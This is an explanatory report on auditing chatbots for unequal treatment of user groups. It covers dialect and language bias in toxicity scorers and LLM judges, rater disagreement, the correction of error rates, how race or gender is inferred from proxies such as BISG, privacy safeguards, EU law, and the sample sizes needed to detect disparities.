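African-American English is the most studied case of unequal error by dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

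A higher flag rate doesn't prove that the scorer is wrong, because the tweets themselves might differ. But some of the difference clearly came from the raters. Sap's team found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they were told its likely dialect (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters with the most racist beliefs were more likely than others to let anti-Black remarks pass and to see toxicity in African-American English. A scorer trained on those raters' labels would miss abuse of Black users and flag their ordinary speech.

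*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters that screen prompts for image generators. Rewriting prompts in some dialects substantially changed the filters' error rates, while adding typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount made almost no difference. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that scorers simply do badly on unfamiliar text. Indian English had little effect, so the problem didn't extend to every departure from standard American English.

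Language models can misread the dialect too. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection models, including one based on GPT-4o mini. In texts with many features of African-American English, the best models more often detected anger and disgust that human raters did not, and the GPT model missed joy four times as often as in texts with few such features. The study did not measure toxicity, but a judge that mistakes enthusiasm for anger could easily score a friendly message as hostile.

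Reclaimed slurs are a related problem, because the same word can be an attack from an outsider and a sign of affection within the group. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four classifiers, two of them commercial. The classifiers correctly passed between about 18% and 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

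### Other languages, and hate without slurs

Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to Hartmann and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.5, an operator would count the English insult and miss the Hindi one. If a chatbot insulted Hindi and English speakers equally often in their own languages, it would seem to treat the Hindi speakers better. Scores can also be too high, as when Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Comparing raw scores between languages is therefore unreliable unless people have checked the scorer in each one.

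Scorers also miss hate that contains no slurs or swear words. *Lost in Moderation* measured this on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate and harmless statements about minorities. Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful statements, Microsoft's 64% and Perspective 75%. On Civil Comments, a set of longer and more explicit comments, Perspective missed only 21%. A language model wrote the ToxiGen statements, so they may not resemble real posts, but Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful posts in a dataset of real ones. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught some of the statements it missed. These misses matter because a modern chatbot is probably more likely to condescend to a user or repeat a stereotype than to use a slur.

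### Are guard models and LLM judges better?

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues tested three recent ones in eleven languages, along with a word list and an older type of classifier. Native speakers wrote or checked the two sets of test cases. One set contained harmless sentences that look like hate, such as criticism that quotes a hateful remark, and the other contained hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The table shows the results for the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

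| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard barely distinguished hateful from harmless sentences in Hindi, with an AUC of 0.54 for both, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 respectively in English. Both models also flagged the smallest share of harmless sentences in Hindi, so an operator who tracked only false positives would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best. The small version of Qwen3Guard reached 0.73 in English and 0.54 in Hindi, so the larger model was much better in English but no better in Hindi. If this pattern holds for other scorers, upgrading the scorer could widen the difference in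 accuracy between user groups even though no group is worse off.

The figures don't predict error rates on ordinary traffic, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult. The guard models are also built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than to detect hate speech. The comparison between languages is still informative, and native speakers did much better than the models on nearly all of the same cases.

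General-purpose LLM judges show a similar weakness in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three judges, including GPT-4o, with people who decided whether a model had complied with or refused a request. Agreement was typically above 85%, but notably lower and less consistent in Igbo, a Nigerian language. An operator could also get different disparities between user groups from two reasonable judges. A survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describes research in which some older model families consistently found too little abuse, while others, trained to be cautious, found too much. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used two LLM judges, which agreed less on ToxiGen than on most of the paper's other benchmarks.

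Even the name of a group can change an LLM judge's score. In an illustration from *When to Invoke*, a model scores the same hateful sentence at 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. The paper proposes measuring how much the score varies as the name changes and, when the variation is large, asking the model again with instructions to ignore the name. In the illustration, the new scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. But the instructions also tell the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so the agreement shows mainly that the model followed them. Checking whether 0.72 is the right score requires human labels.

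### When raters disagree

All these tests use human labels as the correct answers, but people often disagree about toxicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.27 in a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote.

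Some of the disagreement between raters depends on whether they belong to the group a text is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of that group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings to content targeting Asian people, but higher ones to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Outsiders may therefore overlook harm in some cases and, in others, see harm where members of the group see none, for instance in a reclaimed slur.

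The main argument against majority voting is that a small group almost never wins. Suppose 5% of raters belong to group B, and all of them consider a remark demeaning while nobody else does. If three randomly chosen raters vote on it, the label will be "toxic" only if at least two of them come from group B, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. A scorer trained on such labels learns to rate the remark as harmless, so the operator's dashboard will show no problem however often the chatbot makes it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered identifiable kinds of content unsafe that the majority considered safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the research, cites an experiment in which changing the members of a simulated jury of raters changed 14% of toxicity verdicts.

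There are also good reasons to average ratings. Raters misread texts, get tired and misunderstand instructions, and a majority vote removes some of the resulting mistakes. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorted its raters' disagreements by cause and found that some were errors, some were cases where both answers were correct, and some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues against voting but concedes that, with three raters per post, it can't distinguish a real difference in values from noise. Group membership may also explain little of the disagreement. In the chatbot safety dataset, which had 123 ratings per conversation, raters' demographics were only weakly related to their ratings, although age had a strong effect in the toxicity dataset.

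Comparing user groups is another reason to use a common standard. If group A's raters judged the replies to group A, and group B's raters judged the replies to group B, a disparity might only mean that one set of raters was stricter. An operator can avoid defaulting to the majority's standard by keeping the individual ratings and having raters from both groups judge replies to both groups. If group B's toxicity rate is higher by both groups' standards, the finding doesn't depend on whose standard is right. If it is higher only by group B's standard, the operator has found replies that B's members object to and others don't notice, and can read them before deciding what to do. Having people rate everything this way would be expensive, but *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a scorer to predict how different groups of raters would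 judge a text, which could make the comparison affordable.

### How a scorer can create a disparity

Suppose that a chatbot treats two groups identically. In both groups, 0.5% of conversations are toxic, and the scorer catches 80% of the toxic ones (its sensitivity). The only difference is the false positive rate, which is 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B, perhaps because group B writes in a dialect that the scorer misreads. For 100,000 conversations from each group, the results would be as follows.

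| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 500 | 500 |
| Toxic and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless conversations | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| Harmless but flagged | 498 | 1,493 |
| All flagged | 898 | 1,893 |
| Observed rate | 0.90% | 1.89% |

The dashboard would show group B receiving toxic replies about twice as often as group A, although the scorer's errors cause the whole difference. Harmless conversations outnumber toxic ones by 199 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of only 1.5%, 79% of group B's flags are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) notes that, in general, when the content being measured is rare, false positives affect the accuracy of the measured rate far more than misses do.

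Unequal sensitivity can hide a real disparity between groups. Suppose 0.5% of conversations in group A and 1.0% in group B are toxic, and the scorer's false positive rate is 0.5% in both. If the scorer catches 80% of the toxic conversations in group A but only 40% in group B, it will flag about 0.90% of all conversations in each group. The dashboard would show equal rates even though members of group B received toxic replies twice as often.

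### Correcting the rates

If the operator knows the scorer's error rates, it can work back to the true rate. The observed rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges:

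true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first example, before rounding, the observed rates are 0.8975% and 1.8925%. The correction gives:

- Group A: (0.8975% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.80 − 0.005) = 0.5%
- Group B: (1.8925% − 1.5%) ÷ (0.80 − 0.015) = 0.5%

The disparity disappears, but only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. If the operator had instead measured a single false positive rate for all users, 95% of whom belong to group A in the running example, that rate would be 0.55%. The corrected figures would then be 0.44% for group A and 1.69% for group B, a nearly fourfold disparity that is larger than the one in the uncorrected figures.

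The correction also has limits when the scorer is weak. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. It labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. When the observed rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the study replaces with zero. A judge with that false positive rate would be of little use for measuring toxicity that occurs in 0.5% of conversations.

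Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures in conversations with automated agents that handle transactions. When such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate, so a reading of zero is not evidence that the system is safe. When it does flag something, with a sensitivity of 20% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by more than five.

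### What people have to label in each group

The operator needs two kinds of human-labelled conversations from each group: harmless ones to estimate the false positive rate, and toxic ones to estimate the sensitivity. If people labelled 1,000 random conversations from group B, they would find only about 5 toxic ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity. They would also find about 15 false alarms, though by chance the number could easily be 11 or 19. The corrected toxic rate for group B would be about 1.0% with 11 false alarms and zero with 19.

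Starting with the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 400 flagged conversations from each group, they would find about 178 toxic ones in group A and 85 in group B. Multiplying each group's observed rate by the share of its flags that were correct gives about 0.40% for both. This is only the rate of toxic conversations that the scorer caught, but it is enough to show that false alarms explain the disparity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a similar strategy to find rare cases in police crash reports. It applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, because at a prevalence near one in 1,000, even slightly imperfect specificity (the share of negative cases correctly left unflagged) would have produced far more false cases than true ones.

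The operator still has to find out what the scorer missed to get from 0.40% to the full 0.5%. In group B, about 100 toxic conversations are among the 98,000 that the scorer did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. The operator can use a second scorer to pick out suspicious conversations, have people read more of those, and weight the results as in the previous section. It should not just reuse a convenient set of labelled examples, because *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that the correction goes wrong if the scorer's errors on the labelled set differ from its errors on real traffic.

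The reviewers also have to understand how each group speaks, because the correction removes only the mistakes they recognise. If they misjudge group B's dialect as the scorer does, they will confirm the scorer's false alarms as toxic, and the disparity will remain.

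## How are users sorted into groups when their identity is not recorded?

The operator needs to know which group each conversation comes from to correct a scorer's errors for each group. It can ask users, use existing account data, or guess from a proxy attribute, a recorded feature such as a first name or postcode that tends to go with group membership. Each method mislabels or omits some users, which can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

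### Asking users, and using account data

Asking users is the most direct method, and often the only reliable one for attributes such as religion or gender identity. But many people don't answer. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, note that US health insurers lack race data on most of their members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer.

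Missing answers barely distort a group's measured toxicity rate if the model treats users who answer and users who don't alike. But suppose half of group B writes in a strong dialect and gets toxic replies in 1.0% of conversations, while the other half writes standard English and gets them in 0.2%. The rate for the whole group is 0.60%. If 10% of the dialect writers and 30% of the others state their group, the rate among those who answered is 0.40%. The operator can look for this problem by comparing users who answered with those who didn't, using data it records for everyone, such as language settings.

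Account data are easy to obtain, but they often don't exactly match the group of interest. A Hindi speaker may use the English interface and write in Hindi, so detecting the language of the messages works better than relying on the interface setting. A user's country is a weak indicator of ethnicity or religion, and a teenager can enter a false date of birth.

### First names

An operator can guess a user's gender by looking up what share of people with the same first name are women. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which checks lenders for discrimination, does this with name data from the Social Security Administration. The result depends on the country, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Nicknames and invented usernames often have no match.

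These errors matter less in counterfactual replay. OpenAI changes the name to see how the model's responses vary with what the name suggests, so it makes no difference whether a particular user called Mary is a woman.

### Surname and postcode

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, but regulators still have to check whether lenders discriminate. The CFPB therefore estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which it describes in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The estimates supported a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank.

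For each person, the calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the surname in a census table to find what share of people with that name belong to each group.
2. Look up the address to find what share of each group's national adult population lives in that neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

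As a formula:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

According to the CFPB, 73% of Americans called Smith are White. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | White | Black | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Smith | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Adults living in this neighbourhood, per million in the group | 2 | 20 | 4 |
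| Product | 1.46 | 4.40 | 0.20 |
| Estimated probability | 24% | 73% | 3% |

The surname alone suggests that this person is White, but the address makes it more likely that they are Black. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true. For example, Asian Americans with Vietnamese surnames and those with Indian surnames tend to live in different places.

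The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had stated their race. For White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97, close to a perfect 1. For Native American and multiracial applicants, it was only 0.68. The CFPB had also dropped 12% of the original sample, nearly all because their surnames were not in the census table, which covers only surnames held by at least 100 people. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that many of the missing surnames belong to minorities. In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), Greengard and Gelman found that the method's relative accuracy is poor for small populations. Errors within a population also tend to go in the same direction, so a larger sample would not cancel them out.

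Replacing the probabilities with definite labels adds further errors. When the CFPB counted only applicants with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic, it found 8,314 Hispanic applicants instead of the true 11,073. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) assigned each registered voter in Florida to the most likely group and overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities instead underestimated it by 1.4 points.

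A chatbot operator may have no surname or address for users who don't pay. For paying users, a billing postcode may be enough location data, since *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) reports that most of the gain from adding location comes from the postcode alone. Outside the United States, the necessary census tables rarely exist. Chasalow and colleagues replace the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write, and combine them with data on where each group lives. The lists aren't enough by themselves, because the list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. With the location data, the method was about as accurate as BISG on US voters, and it also estimated the religious sect of voters in Lebanon well.

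### What users write

A dialect detector estimates from spelling, vocabulary and grammar whether a text is in a given dialect. It needs only the messages, and it suits harms in which the model reacts to the dialect rather than the person's background. It is a poor guide to ethnicity, because many members of an ethnic group write standard English and outsiders borrow features of the dialect. The same person may write in dialect when chatting and in standard English when drafting a job application. If the toxicity scorer mistakes the features the detector uses for toxicity, its false alarms will be concentrated in the conversations labelled as dialect.

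A language model can instead read a whole conversation for clues to who the user is, such as a mention of a school exam or a mosque. (A later section covers a 2026 test of how well a model infers such traits.) This could produce a label for almost every user, but many of the guesses would rest on stereotypes. If the model labels people who ask about make-up as women and people who ask about car repairs as men, the measured disparity between women and men will partly reflect the difference in topics. The operator can reduce this problem by accepting only explicit statements, such as "I'm 70", but this would leave most users unlabelled.

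### People the categories leave out

Name tables that record only male and female assign every non-binary user to the wrong group and misclassify some transgender users. If a chatbot gave toxic replies mainly to these users, the replies would be split between the figures for men and women, and neither figure would change much. The operator could detect this only by asking users about their gender identity or reading their complaints.

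Racial categories can be too coarse. The CFPB's version of BISG has six, which follow US government definitions from 1997. It puts Hispanic people of any race in one category, so a Black Dominican user counts only as Hispanic. People of Middle Eastern descent count as White, although a chatbot might well treat them differently from other White users. Nothing like the surname table exists for other attributes, such as disability and sexual orientation.

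### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Even with perfect labels, an operator who looks at one attribute at a time can miss a disparity. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives a positive result only to Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, men and women both get positive results half the time, and so do Black and White people. The next table applies the idea to toxic replies from a chatbot, again with four groups of equal size.

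| Toxic-reply rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 0.60% | 0.10% | 0.35% |
| White users | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.35% |
| Both | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% |

A dashboard with only totals by race and by gender would show no disparity, even though Black men and White women receive toxic replies six times as often as Black women and White men.

The pattern in the table is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later research in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial disparities between combinations of attributes.

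The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but they found that ordinary learning algorithms could do it well enough in practice. The algorithm searches for a rule, based on the protected attributes, that picks out people whom the classifier treats differently from the rest. Their measure multiplies a subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, so a severe problem in a very small subgroup may count for little.

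No imperfect classifier can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. An operator therefore has to choose, before looking at the results, which attributes may define a subgroup.

Combinations also magnify the problem of unreliable labels. If an operator guesses race and gender separately, and each guess is right 90% of the time, both will be right for only about 81% of users. The numbers become small too. Dividing group B's 50,000 monthly conversations by gender and four age bands leaves about 6,250 in each subgroup, or about 6 toxic ones at a rate of 0.10%. (The next section covers how much chance affects such small counts.)

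### How wrong labels shrink a disparity

In the running example, the true toxic-reply rates in the second month were 0.60% for group B and 0.10% for group A. Suppose that 60% of the conversations labelled B really come from group B, and 98% of those labelled A come from group A. If mislabelled users get toxic replies as often as others in their true group, the operator will measure these rates:

- Labelled B: 0.60 × 0.60% + 0.40 × 0.10% = 0.40%
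- Labelled A: 0.98 × 0.10% + 0.02 × 0.60% = 0.11%

The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.29 percentage points, and the ratio from 6 to about 3.6. Yet 96% of all labels are correct, because group A is so large. The 2% of group A labels that are wrong cover about 19,000 conversations, equal to 38% of group B's total. Overall accuracy, such as the 85% that *STRATA* (2025) reports for BISG on Florida voters, is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a measured disparity is.

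Chasalow and colleagues give a general formula for two groups:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of B labels that are wrong − share of A labels that are wrong)

In the example, the measured gap is 0.50 × (1 − 0.40 − 0.02) = 0.29. An operator that knows the error rates, perhaps from users who stated their group, can divide 0.29 by 0.58 to recover the true gap of 0.50. If the labels are only slightly better than guesses, the divisor is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any chance error in the measured gap.

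With more than two groups, labeling errors can not only shrink a gap but also make a well-treated group look badly treated. This can happen when the group's label also covers many people from a badly treated group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the result for each label becomes a mixture of the results for all the groups whose members were given that label. *STRATA* cites research on small-business loans in which errors in guessing race biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

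### How a proxy can exaggerate a disparity

In several studies of lending, BISG overstated racial disparities, the opposite of what the formula predicts. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an imaginary lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will find approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

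The formula fails here because the people with wrong labels aren't typical of their group. The 30 members of group B whom the auditor labels A all got loans, because they live in the rich neighbourhood. A proxy tends to exaggerate a disparity when it is related to the outcome, as neighbourhood is through income. But if the lender also favoured group A within each neighbourhood, the proxy would hide some of that difference by mixing the groups.

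The same can happen in a chatbot. In the earlier case, half of group B writes in a strong dialect and has a toxic-reply rate of 1.0%, while the other half has a rate of 0.2%. If a dialect detector labels only the first half as B, the measured rates are 1.0% for B and about 0.10% for A, and the gap is 0.90 percentage points instead of 0.50. The larger figure is correct for people who write in the dialect compared with everyone else, but wrong as a disparity between ethnic groups, so a dashboard should name what the label records.

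Chen and colleagues suggest weighting each person across the groups by probability instead of assigning a definite label. The Smith in the earlier example would count as 0.73 of a Black user and 0.24 of a White one. This measures the disparity correctly if people with the same proxy value have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. If group B does worse than group A among people with the same value, the method understates the disparity. In a test on about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race guessed from the census tract, definite labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Accepting only labels with a probability above 90% overstated the gaps more than a 50% cutoff did, and left 63% of the applicants without a label.

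### Bounds without individual labels

Because proxies can overstate or understate disparities, Kallus and colleagues recommend calculating the full range of disparities consistent with the data. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in each of two postcodes. The operator knows each postcode's population from a census, and how many users in each postcode had a harmless request refused, but not which users belong to which group.

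| | From group B | From group A | Users refused | Refused users from B: fewest | Refused users from B: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 900 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Postcode 2 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 500 |

In postcode 1, even if the chatbot refused all 100 members of group A, the other 300 refusals must have gone to group B. In general, if a share p of the people in a postcode belong to group B and the chatbot refuses a share r, the share who are both refused and in group B lies between these limits:

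- at least p + r − 1, or zero if that is negative
- at most p or r, whichever is smaller

The refusal rate is therefore between 30% and 50% for group B and between 0% and 20% for group A. When B's rate is at its lowest, A's is at its highest, so the gap is between 10 and 50 points. The operator can conclude, without labelling anyone, that the chatbot refuses group B more often, but can't say by how much without a further assumption. Weighting users by probability would give a gap of 24 points, and correcting definite labels with the formula would give 37.5. Kallus and colleagues proved that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the exact gap unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome.

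For rare events, the bounds are usually too wide to be useful. In the running example, there were 1,250 toxic conversations and 50,000 conversations from group B. With the imperfect labels described above, all or none of the 1,250 could have come from group B. The gap could be anywhere from −0.13 to 2.5 points, so the operator could not tell which group was worse off.

A plausible assumption can narrow the range. A method by McCartan, Fisher and their colleagues assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is riskier for a chatbot that can see the user's name, because the model might respond to the name itself.

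### Is it acceptable to guess?

Someone who never told a chatbot their religion or sexual orientation may object to the operator guessing it, whatever the purpose. A stored guess can leak, an advertising team can reuse it, and the police can demand it. In countries that persecute people for their faith or sexuality, even a wrong guess could put someone in danger. Chasalow and colleagues succeeded in estimating Lebanese voters' sect, which suggests that such guesses are becoming easy to make.

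The argument for guessing users' groups is that an operator without labels may never find out that it is treating a group badly. Kallus and colleagues note that missing race data has made it impractical to monitor racial differences in health care. The objection to guessing therefore seems strongest against permanent labels on individual accounts, and weaker against totals that nobody can trace back to a person. Several techniques let an operator calculate such totals while exposing less information about individual users.

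With separate custody, another team or an outside body keeps the list of who belongs to which group. The operator sends it the account numbers from flagged conversations and gets back only the totals for each group. The operator can still learn a user's group by requesting the same totals twice, the second time without that user, and comparing the results.

With secure computation, no one needs to hold the full list. For example, a label might be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The user's device splits the label into two random-looking numbers, such as 58 and −57 for a label of 1, and sends them to two separate servers. Each server adds up its numbers for the flagged conversations, and adding the two sums gives the number of flagged conversations from group B. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one number alone reveals nothing. The protection fails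 if the servers pool their data, and the published total can still identify someone if the group is very small.

Differential privacy addresses that risk by adding random noise to the published totals. It guarantees that including or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a simple count with ε = 1, the noise typically shifts the result by one or two. That hardly matters for group B's 300 toxic conversations in the full log, but in a sample that contains only 3, it could hide the problem or make it look twice as large. The operator has to add more noise to protect a user who has many conversations. Publishing new figures every month also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

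These techniques limit who can see a label, but they don't satisfy someone who objects to the guess itself. To meet that objection, the operator needs consent. It can recruit a panel of volunteers who state their own group and agree to let it analyse their conversations. A panel can also cover attributes that no proxy predicts well, such as disability. If 2,000 volunteers from group B each had 10 conversations a month, the operator would expect about 120 toxic conversations a month at a rate of 0.60%. The main weakness is that volunteers may differ from other members of the group, and may write differently when they know they are being watched. A later section covers the measurement programmes with privacy protections that Airbnb and Meta have built.

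### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. Gender, age and language are not special categories, so an operator can use them with an ordinary legal basis. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so an operator cannot avoid it by guessing a user's traits.

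The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a. This also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including ordinary chatbots. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Slightly ruder replies to one ethnic group might not meet that test.

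The operator must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The operator limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the operator documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
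- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the sensitive data was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers kept it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rest of the GDPR still applies.

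Counterfactual replay with invented names requires no sensitive data about users, so an operator that wants to use such data under Article 4a would have to explain what replay would miss, such as harms that arise from a group's typical questions. The ban on access by other parties makes it risky to entrust the labels to an outside body. The deletion rule prevents an operator from keeping individual labels indefinitely to extend a trend line, though the operator could presumably keep anonymous monthly totals. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits but does not require operators to look for bias in this way.

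## How much data does it take to tell a disparity from chance?

Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes and every group label is right. In the earlier sample of 10,000 conversations from each group, the operator expected about 10 toxic ones from group A and 60 from group B. By chance it might find 6 and 70, or 14 and 52, but the disparity would be obvious either way. If group B's true rate were only 0.20%, the expected counts would be 10 and 20. The operator might then find 13 and 16, which are too close to show a disparity.

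A significance test calculates a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real disparity. With 10,000 conversations from each group, the test's power to detect a difference between rates of 0.10% and 0.20% is only about 45%.

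### Rare events and small groups

A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed from each group for 80% power at the 5% level. Here p_A and p_B are the true rates:

conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.10% and 0.20%, the result is 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001², or about 23,500. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluations of language models, can do this calculation. The table gives other cases.

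| Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Conversations needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.60% | 2,200 |
| 0.10% | 0.20% | 23,500 |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,900 |
| 4% | 8% | 550 |

Detecting a doubling from 0.10% takes about 43 times as many conversations as detecting a doubling from 4%. In both cases, the operator ends up with a little over 20 events in group A and about 45 in group B. Detection depends on the number of events, and it takes many conversations to find enough rare ones.

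Disparities are harder to detect in small groups. Group B has 5% of the traffic, so a uniform sample would need 470,000 conversations to include 23,500 from B. Oversampling B avoids this, but a group with only 5,000 conversations a month would need almost five months of data, and the model might change in that time. Scoring more of group A's conversations reduces the number needed from B, but only to about 15,800, even if the operator scores all 950,000 of A's.

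An imperfect scorer raises the number of conversations needed much further. If it catches 80% of toxic conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones in both groups, true rates of 0.10% and 0.20% become observed rates of 0.58% and 0.66%. Telling those apart takes about 153,000 conversations from each group. For rare harms, a more accurate scorer can help more than a larger sample.

The formula assumes that the measured rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this assumption for small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it only if there are at least 30 cases of each outcome both inside and outside the group. At a toxic rate of 0.10%, collecting 30 toxic cases takes about 30,000 conversations.

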